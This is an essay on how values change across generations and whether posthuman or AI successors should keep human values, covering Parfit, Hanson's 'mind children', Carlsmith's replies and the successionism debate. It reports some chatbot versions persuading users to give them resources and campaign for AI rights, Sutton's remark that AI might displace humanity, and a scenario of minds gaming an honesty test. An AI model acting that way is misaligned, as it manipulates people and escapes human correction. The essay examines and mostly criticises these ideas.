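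In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander imagines that someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that will make him 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. He would still be very peaceful and could give the money to charity, so he accepts, and the offer is repeated. The original Gandhi might judge that five pills are safe. But after taking them he has only 95 per cent of his pacifism and does not mind going down to 90, so he continues, and eventually he is killing people in the streets of Delhi. Alexander suggests that Gandhi set a limit before he starts, because at 95 per cent he will want to set it at 90. He also suggests a way to enforce the limit, such as giving a friend his most valuable possessions to destroy if he takes a sixth pill.

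A lineage could set a similar limit by comparing every generation with the first instead of with its predecessor. With the 80 per cent rule, this would allow four steps of ordinary change and then almost none, however good the later generations' reasons were. It would also give one generation a special authority that is hard to justify. If people in the eighth century, about fifty generations ago, had set such a limit, most of us would probably hold values that it ruled out.

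Gandhi differs from a lineage that changes for good reasons because he never discovers anything wrong with pacifism. He sells a little of it at each step, and if the original Gandhi could ask the eventual murderer what he had learned, the murderer could only mention the money. A generation that dropped a commitment because of an argument could repeat that argument to its ancestors. The ancestors might reject their fifth successor after seeing a bare list of its commitments, yet change their minds when they heard how each change came about. They might also hear the whole story and still object. The lineage's approval of each step would not resolve their objection, but the two sides could at least discuss the reasons for the changes.

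### What a chain could carry

A lineage could protect some commitments from change altogether. If it kept ten of its original hundred commitments forever and lost the other ninety at the usual rate, it would still have about seventeen after fifty steps, including the protected ten. If those ten included concern for others' suffering and respect for the truth, the lineage may have kept most of what people hope to preserve.

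The difficulty is choosing the core and then keeping its meaning fixed. A slave-owning society might well have included the right to own slaves in its core. And protecting a sentence such as "cruelty is wrong" is no use if people can change what they count as cruel. Successors might keep repeating it while treating animals, or minds in computers, in ways the founders would have found sickening. To prevent that, the founders would also have to protect how the sentence is applied, and they would soon be protecting nearly everything.

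Alasdair MacIntyre's account of traditions is more flexible. Early in a tradition, members do not systematically question its authoritative texts and teachers. Later they may reformulate even their central goals, including their beliefs about what truth is and how it relates to rationality. According to *MacIntyre, Narrative Rationality and Faith*, the tradition still keeps "a certain continuity of directedness", and its members can give a rational narrative of how it developed. MacIntyre thinks a tradition in crisis needs a new version of itself that solves the problem, explains why the old version could not, and stays continuous with beliefs its members shared before.

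Medicine provides a modest example. Doctors once commonly hid a cancer diagnosis from the patient because they thought this was kinder. Most doctors now think that patients have a right to know and usually do better when they can plan for what is coming. Doctors have replaced the commitment to spare patients bad news with something close to its opposite. But a doctor from 1950 could follow the argument for the change, because it appeals partly to the good of patients, which that doctor also cared about.

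The winners of any dispute can tell a flattering story about how they won. MacIntyre's requirement that the new version explain a failure of the old one rules out some of these stories. The requirement is most useful when the earlier members could have recognised the failure themselves, as the doctor could have when a patient died without saying goodbye. When they are dead, their successors need a record of the earlier members' objections, or they will answer only the ones they find easy.

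The philosopher Otto Neurath compared people who revise their knowledge to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never put it into dock. People revise their values in a similar way. They can question any commitment, but they have to rely on other commitments to do so. In an example of Parfit's, repairs to a wooden ship in harbour gradually replace all of its original wood over fifty years. It remains the same ship, and the repairs presumably follow the old plan. Neurath's sailors can change the plan as well, so they could gradually turn a hospital ship into a warship while keeping it afloat. For a lineage to preserve its values, then, it isn't enough that each change is supported by the values it has at the time.

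Aspiration, in Callard's sense of pursuing a value that one only partly grasps, can also connect a person's old values to new ones. A man might visit his difficult father mostly from duty, but suspect that other sons find something in such visits that he is missing. After several years, he enjoys his father's company and can say what he had been missing. His values have changed, but the change fulfils something he already wanted.

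A generation could aspire in the same way. Its members might think they do not fully understand fairness, and ask their children to do better. Fifty generations later, an unfamiliar idea of fairness could be what the first generation was looking for. But someone who joins a cult also feels that he finally understands what he was looking for. The son can remember his early suspicion and compare it with what he found, but nobody in a lineage has both the first generation's suspicion and the last generation's understanding, so the successors could be wrong about what their ancestors were looking for.

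### The young Russian

One of Parfit's examples is a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who expects his own chain of changes to go badly. He will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise that she will refuse, even if he begs her. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him and that, if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he does lose them, and he asks her to consent to revoking the document.

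Most people think that whoever receives a promise can release the person who made it, unless something clouds the recipient's judgment, as when a smoker who made you promise not to give him cigarettes begs you for one. But the middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly. If his wife still feels bound, Parfit suggests, it is because she made the promise to the young man she married. Her husband is only that man's "later self", and the young man is no longer there to release her.

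This is persuasive partly because the young man's ideals are attractive. In *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect* (2015), Kevin Tobia reports an experiment in which 140 people read either Parfit's version of the story or one about a young *anti*-socialist who binds himself to keep the land and who, years later, wants to give it to the peasants. Participants used a seven-point scale, on which 1 meant that the young and old men were the same person and the wife was free of her promise, and 7 meant that they were different people and she was still bound by it. The average was 3.63 when the man abandoned socialism and 2.85 when he adopted it.

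Both averages are below the midpoint of 4, so neither group was inclined to think that the young man had ceased to exist. The question also combined whether he was the same man with whether his wife was free. But the two stories describe equally large changes of mind, and people were more inclined to see him as a new man in the story that Tobia counted as a change for the worse. If we judge lineages similarly, the feeling that our remote descendants are "no longer us" may largely express disapproval of them. People who liked the descendants' values might see the same history as humanity maturing.

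The reversed story also shows what is wrong with letting people bind their successors. The young anti-socialist uses the same document and promise, so if the law enforces one man's arrangement because his ideals are essential to him, it has to enforce the other's too. Parfit notes that you can promise to help somebody and all of her later selves, but it is less clear that you can make a promise that binds your own later selves, because it is plausible that people can bind only themselves. Similarly, a generation can undertake to help its successors much more easily than it can commit them to its ideals.

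The document is more reasonable than the promise. Because it requires his wife's consent, the young man cannot abandon the peasants in a moment of greed without persuading someone who knew him when he was generous. But the promise prevents her from considering his reasons. Suppose that at fifty he shows her evidence that moneylenders will take the land from the peasants within a year, and proposes a trust that would protect it. She has promised to refuse him, even though his new plan would serve his original ideals better.

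### Which changes should count as legitimate

Without the promise, the wife would have to distinguish a change of mind she should respect from one she should resist. How the change came about seems relevant. On one version of Parfit's theory of identity, even a radical change of character preserves continuity if it has a normal cause, such as a deliberate choice, growing older, or a response to experience, but a radical and unwanted change produced by "direct tampering with the brain" breaks it.

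Parfit prefers versions that allow abnormal causes. He argues that artificial eyes would be just as good as natural ones if they reliably gave a blind person the same visual experiences. That seems right for *keeping* a value. If an implant preserved a man's love of his children through dementia, his children would have little reason to object to how it worked. Changing a value is different, because the cause may be the only possible justification for the change, and may not justify it.

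Four conditions seem reasonable for such changes. The people who change should know what they are getting into, as far as anyone can tell them. Nobody should manipulate them into it. They should be able to stop or go back. And people who object should be able to say so where the others will hear them.

In two hypothetical towns of uploads, residents value privacy. In the first, thirty volunteers agree to share all their memories with each other for five years. Engineers explain the risks, and any volunteer may leave. A few do, and one of them writes a bitter book that the whole town argues about. The rest report that they had used privacy mainly to avoid ridicule, and that the ridicule stops once everyone's memories are open. More people join, and after a century hardly anyone in the town cares about privacy.

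In the second town, the company that runs the hardware could save money by inspecting residents' memories. Every month it installs an update that makes them slightly less uncomfortable about being watched. It calls the update maintenance and deletes the previous version. Residents say in surveys that they are content. After a century, hardly anyone in this town cares about privacy either.

The two towns end up with the same values, and people in both approved of each change as it came. But the second town fails all four conditions. Its residents do not know about the change and cannot undo it, and the updates gradually remove the discomfort that would have led them to object. The manipulation is also easy to identify, because the updates would have worked just as well if the company had wanted people to dread being watched. In the first town, the volunteers would have reported differently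 if sharing their memories had made them miserable.

The conditions are harder to apply to other cases. The volunteers' children grow up with open memories and never agree to it. No child agrees to their upbringing, so the most we can require is that children learn about the alternatives and can later question what they were taught, and perhaps leave. Reversibility is not always desirable, either. Few people would want a society that has abolished slavery to make it easy to bring back. It is usually enough that people can reopen the question and still have the means to act on a new answer.

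A legitimate change can also be a bad one. The first town may have made a mistake about privacy. Conversely, slave owners who gave up slavery only because an army defeated them did not change through free and informed reflection, but abolition was still a great improvement. The four conditions are therefore a test of whether earlier generations would have reason to see later values as a continuation of their own, not of whether the later values are better. They also apply to only one step at a time, so a lineage could satisfy them fifty times in a row and still end up with values that its first members would hate.

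### Tracking a value through copies and branches

So far each generation has had a single successor, but minds that people can copy may have several, which makes it harder to say what has happened to a value. *A Structural Framework for Succession* (Shkrob, 2026) offers a mathematical framework for such cases. It mainly concerns artificial systems that developers retrain or copy, but Shkrob also intends it to cover institutions, legal bodies and biological lineages.

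Shkrob represents a lineage as a map of states joined by one-way arrows, where each arrow is a change such as a round of retraining. At each state there is a list of the characteristics that somebody is tracking. Each arrow comes with a table of which characteristics after the change count as descendants of which ones before it. If we follow one characteristic along a path through the map, there are three possibilities:

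- It is *preserved* if it has exactly one descendant at every stage.
- It is *diluted* if it always has at least one descendant and at some stage has several.
- It is *dead* if at some stage it has none.

In Shkrob's framework, a characteristic can count as "diluted" without being weakened. If an honest mind makes two perfect copies of itself, its honesty is diluted, although there is now more honesty in the world. The table for a series of changes comes from applying the table for each change in turn, without comparing the start and end directly. If the tables allow a small loss of resemblance at each change, a characteristic can therefore count as "preserved" through fifty changes after losing nearly everything that made it recognisable. In Parfit's terms, it has continuity but may have very little connectedness.

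Once a characteristic has no successors, nothing later along that path can descend from it. If a lineage lost the practice of forgiveness and took it up again two centuries later, the framework would treat this as a new start. That might be wrong if people had learned about forgiveness from their ancestors' novels, because the novels would link the new practice to the old one, and whoever drew up the tables would have left that link out.

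This kind of mistake is possible because the framework takes the tables as given. Shkrob separates the property people want to keep, such as honesty, from the proxy they track in its place. Suppose a lineage of uploads tests its members every year to make sure they never assert anything false. After a few centuries they all pass but are no longer honest, because they have become experts at deceiving each other by choosing which truths to mention. Honesty can also survive when the proxy no longer applies. Descendants who communicated in images might never assert anything, and so have nothing left to test, while taking great care not to mislead anyone.

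Shkrob proves that it is computationally hard in the worst case to determine whether *any* possible series of changes would eliminate a given characteristic, even when every state and table is written out accurately and in full. He also proves that an opportunity to correct a mistake about which descendants to recognise can remain open at every stage without anyone ever taking it. Similarly, residents of the first town of uploads could keep the switch that restores private memories working for a thousand years and never think of using it.

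Sometimes we can swap two descendants without changing anything else on the map. Shkrob's main result about copies is that any rule for choosing heirs that relies only on the map's structure must then select both descendants or neither. He illustrates this with the expression *x*² + 1, which has no simpler factors if we use only real numbers but splits into *x* − *i* and *x* + *i* if we allow complex numbers. Exchanging *i* and −*i* everywhere leaves all the relations between expressions unchanged, so we cannot use those relations to decide which of the two is "the" square root of −1.

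Shkrob admits that this follows almost directly from his definition of a structural rule, but it is still a useful warning to anyone who hopes a detailed enough history will reveal the true heir. In his example, two copies replace an agent that acts with somebody's authority. If only one copy may use that authority, someone has to decide which. They could look for a difference that the map omits, adopt an outside rule such as favouring the copy named in a particular record, or remove one copy from consideration. Finding a difference does not justify relying on it. For example, starting a millisecond earlier seems a poor reason for one copy to receive an estate.

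The problem arises only for things that can have just one heir, as is often true of authority and property. Values can pass to more than one heir. Both copies can be honest, and neither is less honest because the other is too. Parfit makes a similar claim about a person who divides in two. He thinks that what matters in survival can hold between the original person and both resulting people, even though they cannot both be identical to the original. A lineage that splits can therefore preserve its values in every branch. If two branches have preserved them equally well and both claim to speak for their common ancestors, their history will not determine which one should, and they may have to share the role.

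## The view that successors should set their own values

Preserving human values matters less if successors owe us nothing. Some writers think posthumans, especially artificial minds, should decide for themselves what to care about, even if they end up sharing none of our values.

Writers who hold this view usually give two reasons together. The first is that the new minds would be our descendants, and people should not dictate to their descendants. The second is that the new minds would be greater than ours, so their flourishing would matter more than any likeness to us. Someone can accept either reason without the other, because a mind could be our descendant without being greater than ours, or greater without being our descendant.

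### Mind children

In 1987, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that machines would grow into "something transcending everything we know, in whom we can take pride" when they called themselves our descendants, as Webb Wright's *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan* (2026) recounts. According to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Moravec thought that our genes had "finally outsmarted themselves" after four billion years of competing with each other. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he compared intelligent machines to grown children who leave to seek their fortunes while their ageing parents fade away.

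Moravec was less alarmed than many people by the prospect of successors setting their own values. In a passage that Kulveit (2025) quotes in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, he describes our machine successors as "ourselves in more potent form". He finds this reassuring, since such machines would presumably keep much of what we care about. But he is excited by the idea that they will transcend everything we know, and if they do, they may not keep it.

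The economist Robin Hanson, who worked as an AI researcher until 1993, credits Moravec and the computer scientist Marvin Minsky with the idea. He developed it in 2023 in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* and elsewhere. Put together, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human values have always changed greatly, and mostly not because people reasoned their way to new ones.
2. They will go on changing like this even without artificial minds, so our distant human descendants will have values very unlike ours.
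3. Artificial minds will be our descendants too.
4. Our ancestors should not have fixed our values, and we are glad that they did not.
5. Therefore we should not fix the values of our artificial descendants, any more than those of our human ones.

Hanson supports premise 3 by defining "genes" unusually, as whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and that of your descendants. For billions of years these were mostly in DNA, but he thinks that for at least the last ten thousand years most human "genes" have been in culture. People who build artificial minds want to share a world with them, so they give them tendencies towards things like laughter, friendship, law and liberty. When those minds help to build better ones, they will usually pass these tendencies on. Hanson concludes that anyone whose instincts favour fighting artificial minds because they are strange is making "a huge evolutionary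 mistake".

In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith says that Hanson infers too quickly that artificial minds will have values like ours because they will fit into a human economy. A hotel porter, for example, can be charming to guests all day without caring what becomes of them. Hanson also expects laws and social pressure to restrain artificial minds as they restrain people, but Carlsmith doubts that this will work once artificial minds hold most of the physical power.

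Even if Hanson is right about what the first artificial minds will inherit, his premise is in tension with his conclusion. He counts them as our descendants because they inherit our friendship and our law, yet he wants them to be free to "choose what they will become", which includes dropping both. A daughter who rejects everything her parents taught her is still their daughter by birth, but an artificial mind that did the same would be tied to humans only because they had started the process that made it.

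### Which line of descent

A blog post from the following year, *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), argues that Hanson confuses different kinds of inheritance. Humans carry several lines of inheritance, each with its own generations. Machines would inherit from our culture but not from our DNA, unless someone took great trouble to preserve the information in it. On this account, resisting them is not an evolutionary mistake, because one line of descent is competing with another. The post adds that Hanson's definition would also count the gut bacteria people excrete as descendants, and that natural selection has not led us to put their interests first.

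Hanson could answer that DNA is a poor thing to be loyal to. A child gets half of its genes from each parent, so a person inherits on average only about a thousandth of their genes from each ancestor ten generations back. Few people worry about this. Many care far more about passing on a language, a religion or a craft, and a childless teacher may reasonably feel that she lives on in her pupils.

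These are good reasons to think that cultural descent can matter, but they do not show that it makes up for the loss of biological descent. A teacher who lost her children would not be consoled by news that her pupils were thriving. Panickssery's chimpanzees, whose llamas sterilised them, would be in the same position even if the llamas had learned all their manners from chimps.

Hanson also draws an analogy with someone who wants to forbid people to leave Earth, because space is so much bigger that its inhabitants would eventually dominate and might kill everyone who stayed behind. Hanson thinks this is a mistake as long as nobody lives in space, since the two groups are still only kinds of descendant that we might have, rather than sides to choose between. But he allows that some hostility might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to be badly suited to space.

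If descent means birth, that exception covers almost everyone when the successors are artificial minds. A carpenter's grandchildren would be at a severe disadvantage in a world run by software. To avoid this result, Hanson has to count the software as the carpenter's descendant too, so the analogy depends on his broad definition of "genes" and cannot support it.

It is also unclear why an evolutionary mistake should bother anyone. A man who wanted to spread his genes as widely as possible would donate sperm regularly. Most men don't, and nobody thinks their priorities are wrong. Hanson therefore needs a moral claim, premise 4, to show that we should leave artificial minds' values alone, even if those minds are our descendants in every sense.

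### What Aristotle would have wanted

Hanson supports his moral claim with an example from history: we are glad that the ancient Greeks did not make us more like them. Carlsmith replies that almost any being is glad that nobody stopped it from having its values, because it judges by those values. If we accidentally filled the future with creatures that wanted as much suffering as possible, they too would be glad that we had not interfered. Gladness can even count in favour of control, since if the Greeks had managed to hold everyone to their values for ever, today's slave-owning citizens would be grateful to them.

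Carlsmith suggests considering the Greeks' view instead. Suppose we could explain to Aristotle, who defended slavery, why no one is by nature another person's property. According to one traditional story, he would come to agree with us. Preventing abolition would then have been a mistake by his own standards, and on reflection he would be glad he had left us free to abolish slavery.

Nobody can carry out Carlsmith's test, and it is easy to imagine an Aristotle who agrees too readily. But if Blackford is right that we can only choose by our present values, the test correctly bases the decision on those values, and it adds what they would become on reflection.

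Hanson cannot assume that Aristotle would agree with us, because Hanson denies that reasons have had much to do with moral change. If our values came mainly from competition, accident and economic growth, the Greeks might hear everything we have to say and still be appalled. If, like them, we don't try to control the future, we should expect successors whose values would appal us even after we fully understood them. Carlsmith asks why that would be good. Moral realism does not help Hanson, because if careful reflection reveals the moral truth, a future that horrifies us on careful reflection really is horrifying.

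How far reasons have driven moral change is disputed, and Carlsmith suspects that Hanson exaggerates how horrified the Greeks would be. But the more he exaggerates, the less he can use premise 1. Hanson seems to need past values to have changed without good reasons, so that careful reasoning sets no standard for the future. He also seems to need the resulting values to be ones we can recommend to the people who lived before the changes.

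He has several possible answers. The most modest is that he only asks people to be consistent, so those who are untroubled by the strange values of the thirtieth century should not panic about artificial minds with equally strange ones. Carlsmith accepts that this argument raises something "important and uncomfortable". But people can also be consistent by worrying more about both. Carlsmith thinks that if human values, left alone, would drift until the future was worthless by our standards, anyone who wants the future to have value has a reason to exert more control over it, with or without artificial minds.

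Hanson could also say that control would be worse than drift. To keep values fixed for ten thousand years, some authority would have to inspect every nursery and laboratory, and it probably would not stay benign. Carlsmith partly agrees, since he does not want to lock in present opinions either. He wants to leave room for moral progress that we would endorse on reflection, which rules out much control but not all of it.

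A third answer is that values that cannot adapt will not last, so fixing them would be futile. In an interview with Dan Faggella, *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, Hanson warns that humanity is losing the capacities that once made civilisations robust, and that a more adaptive successor will probably replace the present world order. But the need to adapt is a reason to accept some changes, not necessarily others. A family that emigrates to escape a famine, for example, may have to give up its language and trade, but not its love for its children. The argument also fits poorly with the advice to let each generation choose its own values. Hanson complains elsewhere that falling birth rates show modern culture drifting in a maladaptive direction, so he is willing to criticise the values that people have set for themselves.

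Hanson describes completely "aligned" minds, which are made to want what their makers intend, as enslaved or mind-controlled. Carlsmith answers with a thought experiment. A boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only to make paperclips. You push it towards another button, which creates Bill, who cares about moral duties. You have not brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. Once Sally exists, however, altering her against her will looks much more like what Hanson fears. His complaint therefore applies more strongly to retraining a mind that already has its own concerns than to choosing the concerns a new mind will start with.

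Someone has to choose a successor's first values, because a mind needs some values before it can choose others, as it would to choose from Hughes's menu of moral dispositions. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which machines learn from rewards, seems to accept this when he compares artificial minds to children. In a remark quoted by Kulveit, he says "We guide them, teach them," but eventually they "grow into their own beings". This is a reasonable picture of freedom, and it leaves the makers with a large responsibility, because parents do not make a child free by teaching it nothing about other people's pain.

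### Successors that matter more than we do

Only part of Sutton's case rests on parenthood. In a 2015 talk described in *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk*, he imagined that everything fails and AI kills us all, and asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. That question is about how good the future would be, so it doesn't depend on seeing AIs as our children. He has since said that AI might "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist.

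Faggella's podcast centers on what would count as a "worthy successor", a posthuman intelligence that deserves to steer the future after humanity. Kulveit quotes Faggella's description of a mind that is "above man as man is above rodents".

In *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, the philosopher Jon Rueda (2022) sets out the most careful version of the argument in order to reject it. Rueda starts from Julian Savulescu's claim that people who are going to have a child should have the one with the best prospects of a good life. Most people want humanity as a whole to have descendants. If the same rule applies to humanity, and posthuman lives would be the best ones available, we should create posthumans. Rueda calls this the Principle of the Best Interests of Posthumanity, a moral duty to direct enhancement towards a posthuman existence substantially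 more valuable than what came before.

A strict utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible regardless of whose it is, might go further. Suppose that a human life contains one unit of well-being and a posthuman life contains two. Ten billion humans would then have ten billion units, and six billion posthumans would have twelve billion. On this view, if the planet could support only one of these populations, it should support the posthumans. Rueda points out that human extinction would then be a duty to our successors rather than an act of heroic generosity.

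Utilitarians who want to satisfy preferences can object that posthumans who do not exist have no preferences to satisfy. Rueda replies on the principle's behalf by citing the philosopher R. M. Hare's view that an older kind of utilitarian should count the interest that possible happy people have in existing. Many people find that idea strange, because there is nobody to have such an interest before they exist.

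Rueda raises three objections of his own. The first is that a complete replacement would never go smoothly. Large parts of the population would refuse, and humans and posthumans would have to live side by side, perhaps violently. The second is that the project would be unfair. Present people and laboratory animals would bear the burdens for benefits that might never arrive, since an asteroid or a nuclear war could end the project halfway. Both objections would weaken if the change were voluntary, imposed few burdens and brought rewards quickly.

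Rueda's third objection is that the principle tells us to serve the best interests of posthumans, but we do not know what they would count as their interests. To the reply that we already improve the lives of animals without sharing their point of view, he answers that animals exist, so we can study what they prefer, and that posthumans might have several rival ideas of a good life and the independence to choose between them. They might even be dissatisfied with their own level of well-being and seek extinction in favour of something better. If the principle is true, they would have a duty to do so, as would the beings that replaced them.

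### Whose standard of worth

All these arguments compare successors with us, which requires a standard. One option is to judge successors by their own. *Should The Future Be Human?* tells a deliberately bleak story about a machine that kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. It is not conscious, makes no art, and does science only to improve its paperclip production. The outcome fulfills the machine's goal almost perfectly, so if we judged every successor by its own standard, we would have to call this machine worthy, along with any other successor that achieved its goals.

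We could instead judge successors by our own standards. Rueda notes that transhumanists praise posthuman lives for things humans already value, such as intelligence, creativity and long health. Anyone who prefers a successor for those reasons wants it to carry on some human values in a purer or more abundant form. That is a good thing to want, but it doesn't support letting successors value whatever they like. If conscious joy is what makes a successor worthy, we have a reason to make sure it keeps caring about conscious joy.

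The standard might instead be independent of everyone's opinions, as moral realists believe. Faggella could argue that a mind far above ours would be better placed to discover it, just as people understand more than rodents do, and he may well be right. But a successor could understand the standard without caring about it, just as a clever swindler may understand honesty better than his victims do. We would also need a way to tell whether a successor had found the truth or was merely good at persuading us that it had. Kulveit warns against confusing progress in persuasion with progress in moral philosophy, and mentions that some versions of the chatbot ChatGPT 4o persuaded people to give them resources and to campaign for AI rights.

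"Greater than us" is ambiguous in another way. A being might be greater because its interests count for more, perhaps because it can feel more deeply, or because it acts better. It could be greater in one sense without the other. A newborn baby's interests count for a great deal, but nobody would trust it to make decisions for others. Faggella's comparison with rodents is a poor one in this respect, because even if human lives are worth more than the lives of mice, people have not treated mice especially well.

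Carlsmith also addresses critics' charge that people who fear artificial minds treat them as racists treat other races. He observes that explanations of what is wrong with racism usually appeal to something both groups share, such as being a person or being able to suffer. We have to draw some such line to explain why it is fine to eat an apple, or why a talking toy that says "Biden" should not get a vote. Refusing to care about a machine's pain because it is made of silicon would be prejudice, but fearing a neighbour who likes killing people is not, whatever the neighbour is made of.

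A successor that is free to set its own values can also stop being worthy over time. Suppose a council of humans hands control to a mind because it is wise and kind, and promises never to interfere with its values. A century later, after many small revisions, the mind is still wise but has become indifferent. The council's promise allowed it to discard a quality it was chosen for. Supporters of a worthy successor have to say whether the successor must *stay* worthy. If it must, it cannot be free to set all of its own values.

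Rueda suggests a gentler way to respect posthumans' independence: aiming to give them the capabilities to pursue whatever kind of well-being they have reason to value, without choosing it for them, much as a good education does for children. This approach still needs limits, since the capability to reshape the world might include the capability to torment others. One limit would be Hughes's requirement that posthumans keep some fellow-feeling, which would preserve at least one human value while letting them set most of their own.

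### The quarrel over successionism

The debate over these ideas in and around the AI industry has grown more heated since 2025. Kulveit asked why successionism spreads, leaving aside whether it is true. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous, but they also want to think well of themselves. The idea that their work will produce humanity's rightful heirs relieves this tension. So does the idea that replacement is inevitable, because then nobody can be blamed for failing to stop it.

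One reader objected that it is bad form to explain opponents' beliefs psychologically before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI safety. The objection is fair, since a belief can be both comforting and true. Kulveit's account is most useful to believers themselves, who might check the idea more carefully because it casts them as heroes.

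The direct arguments in his appendix are stronger. He allows that some future version of humanity may want to hand over to something else, but argues that people could first become much wiser, individually and collectively, and would then decide better. He also accuses successionists of defending the mild claim that some form of succession might one day be good, then assuming that the most likely forms would be good. Finally, he notes that most people want their children to inherit the future, so a handover today would require force or trickery.

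Sutton's claim that succession is inevitable does not answer this last point, just as a murderer is not excused because his victim would have died eventually. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, describes a Wall Street Journal essay in which David A. Price calls the people who welcome succession "cheerful apocalyptics".

The subject reached a wider public in 2026. In Vox, Sigal Samuel defined successionists as people who see AI as "our rightful heir" and think it is wrong even to align it with human values. The statistician Olle Häggström wrote about them on Substack. Torres complained that the label excuses those who want transformed humans to take over.

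*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a mood that by November was closer to resignation than to cheer. Three weeks after moving to San Francisco, Teslo had found that many people there regarded yielding control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. An employee of a large AI laboratory told her that he did not prefer this, but saw no other option once superintelligence arrived and thought it much better than everybody dying. He hoped that the AI would be kind to people, which means hoping that it would not set all of its own values. He did not claim that it would be his descendant or deserve to rule.

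## Whether moral change is progress or drift

Humans have changed their values many times, and why they did so affects what we should expect of posthumans. If people gave up old values mostly because they found good reasons to, posthumans with unfamiliar values may have found further reasons, which would persuade us too if we could follow them. If human values have mostly drifted, as Hanson believes, nothing about the process makes later values better than earlier ones, and posthumans who no longer shared our values would probably have lost them without good reason.

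Drift here means change without good reasons, and it need not be aimless. An empty boat in a current moves steadily downstream, and so does every other empty boat on the river. Values might likewise move in one direction for centuries because people were getting richer, without anyone having discovered anything. The two hypotheses make different predictions, though some of them are hard to tell apart:

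| | If change follows reasons | If change is drift |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Values move towards positions with better support and seldom move back | Values wander, or move steadily for as long as some outside pressure lasts |
| Separate societies | Societies with little contact reach similar views | Societies agree only if they share conditions or copy each other |
| Argument | Good arguments change minds, and the changes last | People mostly find arguments for changes that have other causes |
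| Those who changed | People who have held both sets of values can explain why the new ones are better | People approve of whatever values they end up with |

### Which way opinion has moved

Kimmo Eriksson and Pontus Strimling's "moral argument theory" predicts which way opinion on a moral issue will move. Nearly everyone treats arguments about harm, fairness and liberty as relevant, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity matter mainly to conservatives. The side of an issue with more of the widely accepted arguments has an "argument advantage", and the theory predicts that it will slowly gain support.

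Suppose that a thousand liberals and a thousand conservatives are each evenly split over gay marriage, and that support for it has the argument advantage. Each year, everyone hears one argument from a random person. Anyone who hears an argument for the other side has a 10 per cent chance of switching, except that liberals who support gay marriage have only a 4 per cent chance. In the first year, 25 liberals switch to supporting it and 10 switch away, a gain of 15. Among conservatives, 25 switch each way. The next year, everyone is slightly more likely to hear from a supporter, so more conservatives switch to supporting gay marriage than switch away.

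Strimling and others first tested the theory on 44 years of American polls, and it predicted both the direction and the speed of change. In *Global directions of change in moral norms* (2025), Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues extended the test to 33 issues in 94 societies. They asked 965 people in the United States and Greece which arguments could support each side of each issue, then compared the answers with surveys going back to the 1980s. The correlation between an opinion's argument advantage and its growth was 0.63, where 1 would be perfect. Acceptance of homosexuality had the largest advantage and grew fastest. The odds of accepting it nearly doubled each decade, which would raise acceptance in a typical country from 30 per cent to about 45 per cent over that time.

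Societies also changed in similar ways. Strimling and colleagues randomly split the countries into two halves 300 times, and the patterns of change in the two halves were always similar, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.95.

Some of the theory's predictions were wrong. Support for giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens fell, even though people think harm and fairness favour it. Strimling and colleagues suggest that growing migration raised worries not captured by moral arguments. In their data, the share of people who think parents may be justified in beating their children also rose slightly across 35 countries, even though the argument advantage strongly favours the opposite view.

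A more general problem is that the researchers measured argument advantage only recently, and people who grew up with gay marriage may find arguments for it easier to think of than their great-grandparents would have. Liberals and conservatives largely agree about which arguments support which side, so the measure does not just record people's own opinions, but both groups live in the same changed culture.

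Countries can also move in the same direction and still grow further apart. Between 1981 and 2022, interviewers for the World Values Survey asked 406,185 people in 76 countries about 40 values, and countries came to differ more on 27 of them. The spread between countries in acceptance of homosexuality grew by 141 per cent. Between 2000 and 2020, income per person rose from about $25,000 to about $50,000 in both Canada and Hong Kong. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Someone who believes that reasons drive moral change can say that Hong Kong is moving in the same direction as Canada and will catch up.

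That reply does not work for values on which countries have moved in opposite directions. The share of Australians who thought obedience important in children fell from 39 to 18 per cent, while in Pakistan it rose from 32 to 49 per cent. Neighbouring countries' values have become more alike even as values have diverged worldwide, which suggests that people take many of their values from those around them. The divergence has slowed since the early rounds of the survey, so forty years may be too short to show where it leads.

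Over the longer period since the Enlightenment, moral concern may not have expanded steadily, though most people expect that it has. Jetter (2025), in *On the post-Enlightenment evolution of moral universalism*, counted words in 15 million books published between 1800 and 2000 in American and British English, French, Spanish, German and Italian. Language expressing concern for everyone, regardless of group, became markedly rarer in all of them, and he found the same pattern in Chinese, Russian and Hebrew. But books changed in other ways too, as publishers brought out more technical manuals and fewer sermons, and people may write less about equality once they take it for granted.

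### Persuasion and the death of the unpersuaded

Opinion could move towards the side with better arguments without the arguments causing the shift. One check is whether people who argue more have changed more. *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2022) used two American surveys, with 4,395 and 17,653 respondents. Liberals who often discussed politics held more liberal moral opinions than liberals who rarely did, especially on issues with a large argument advantage. Among conservatives, discussion made little difference. The theory predicts both results, but the first could also arise because committed liberals enjoy talking about politics.

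An experiment can rule out that explanation. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (2025), Jansson and Strimling gave 375 people moral arguments on nine issues. Arguments from harm and fairness were generally more persuasive than the others, particularly for liberals. Earlier experiments had mixed results. Strimling told the magazine Nautilus that the process cannot work unless people discuss the issues, so we should not expect it where governments prevent such discussion.

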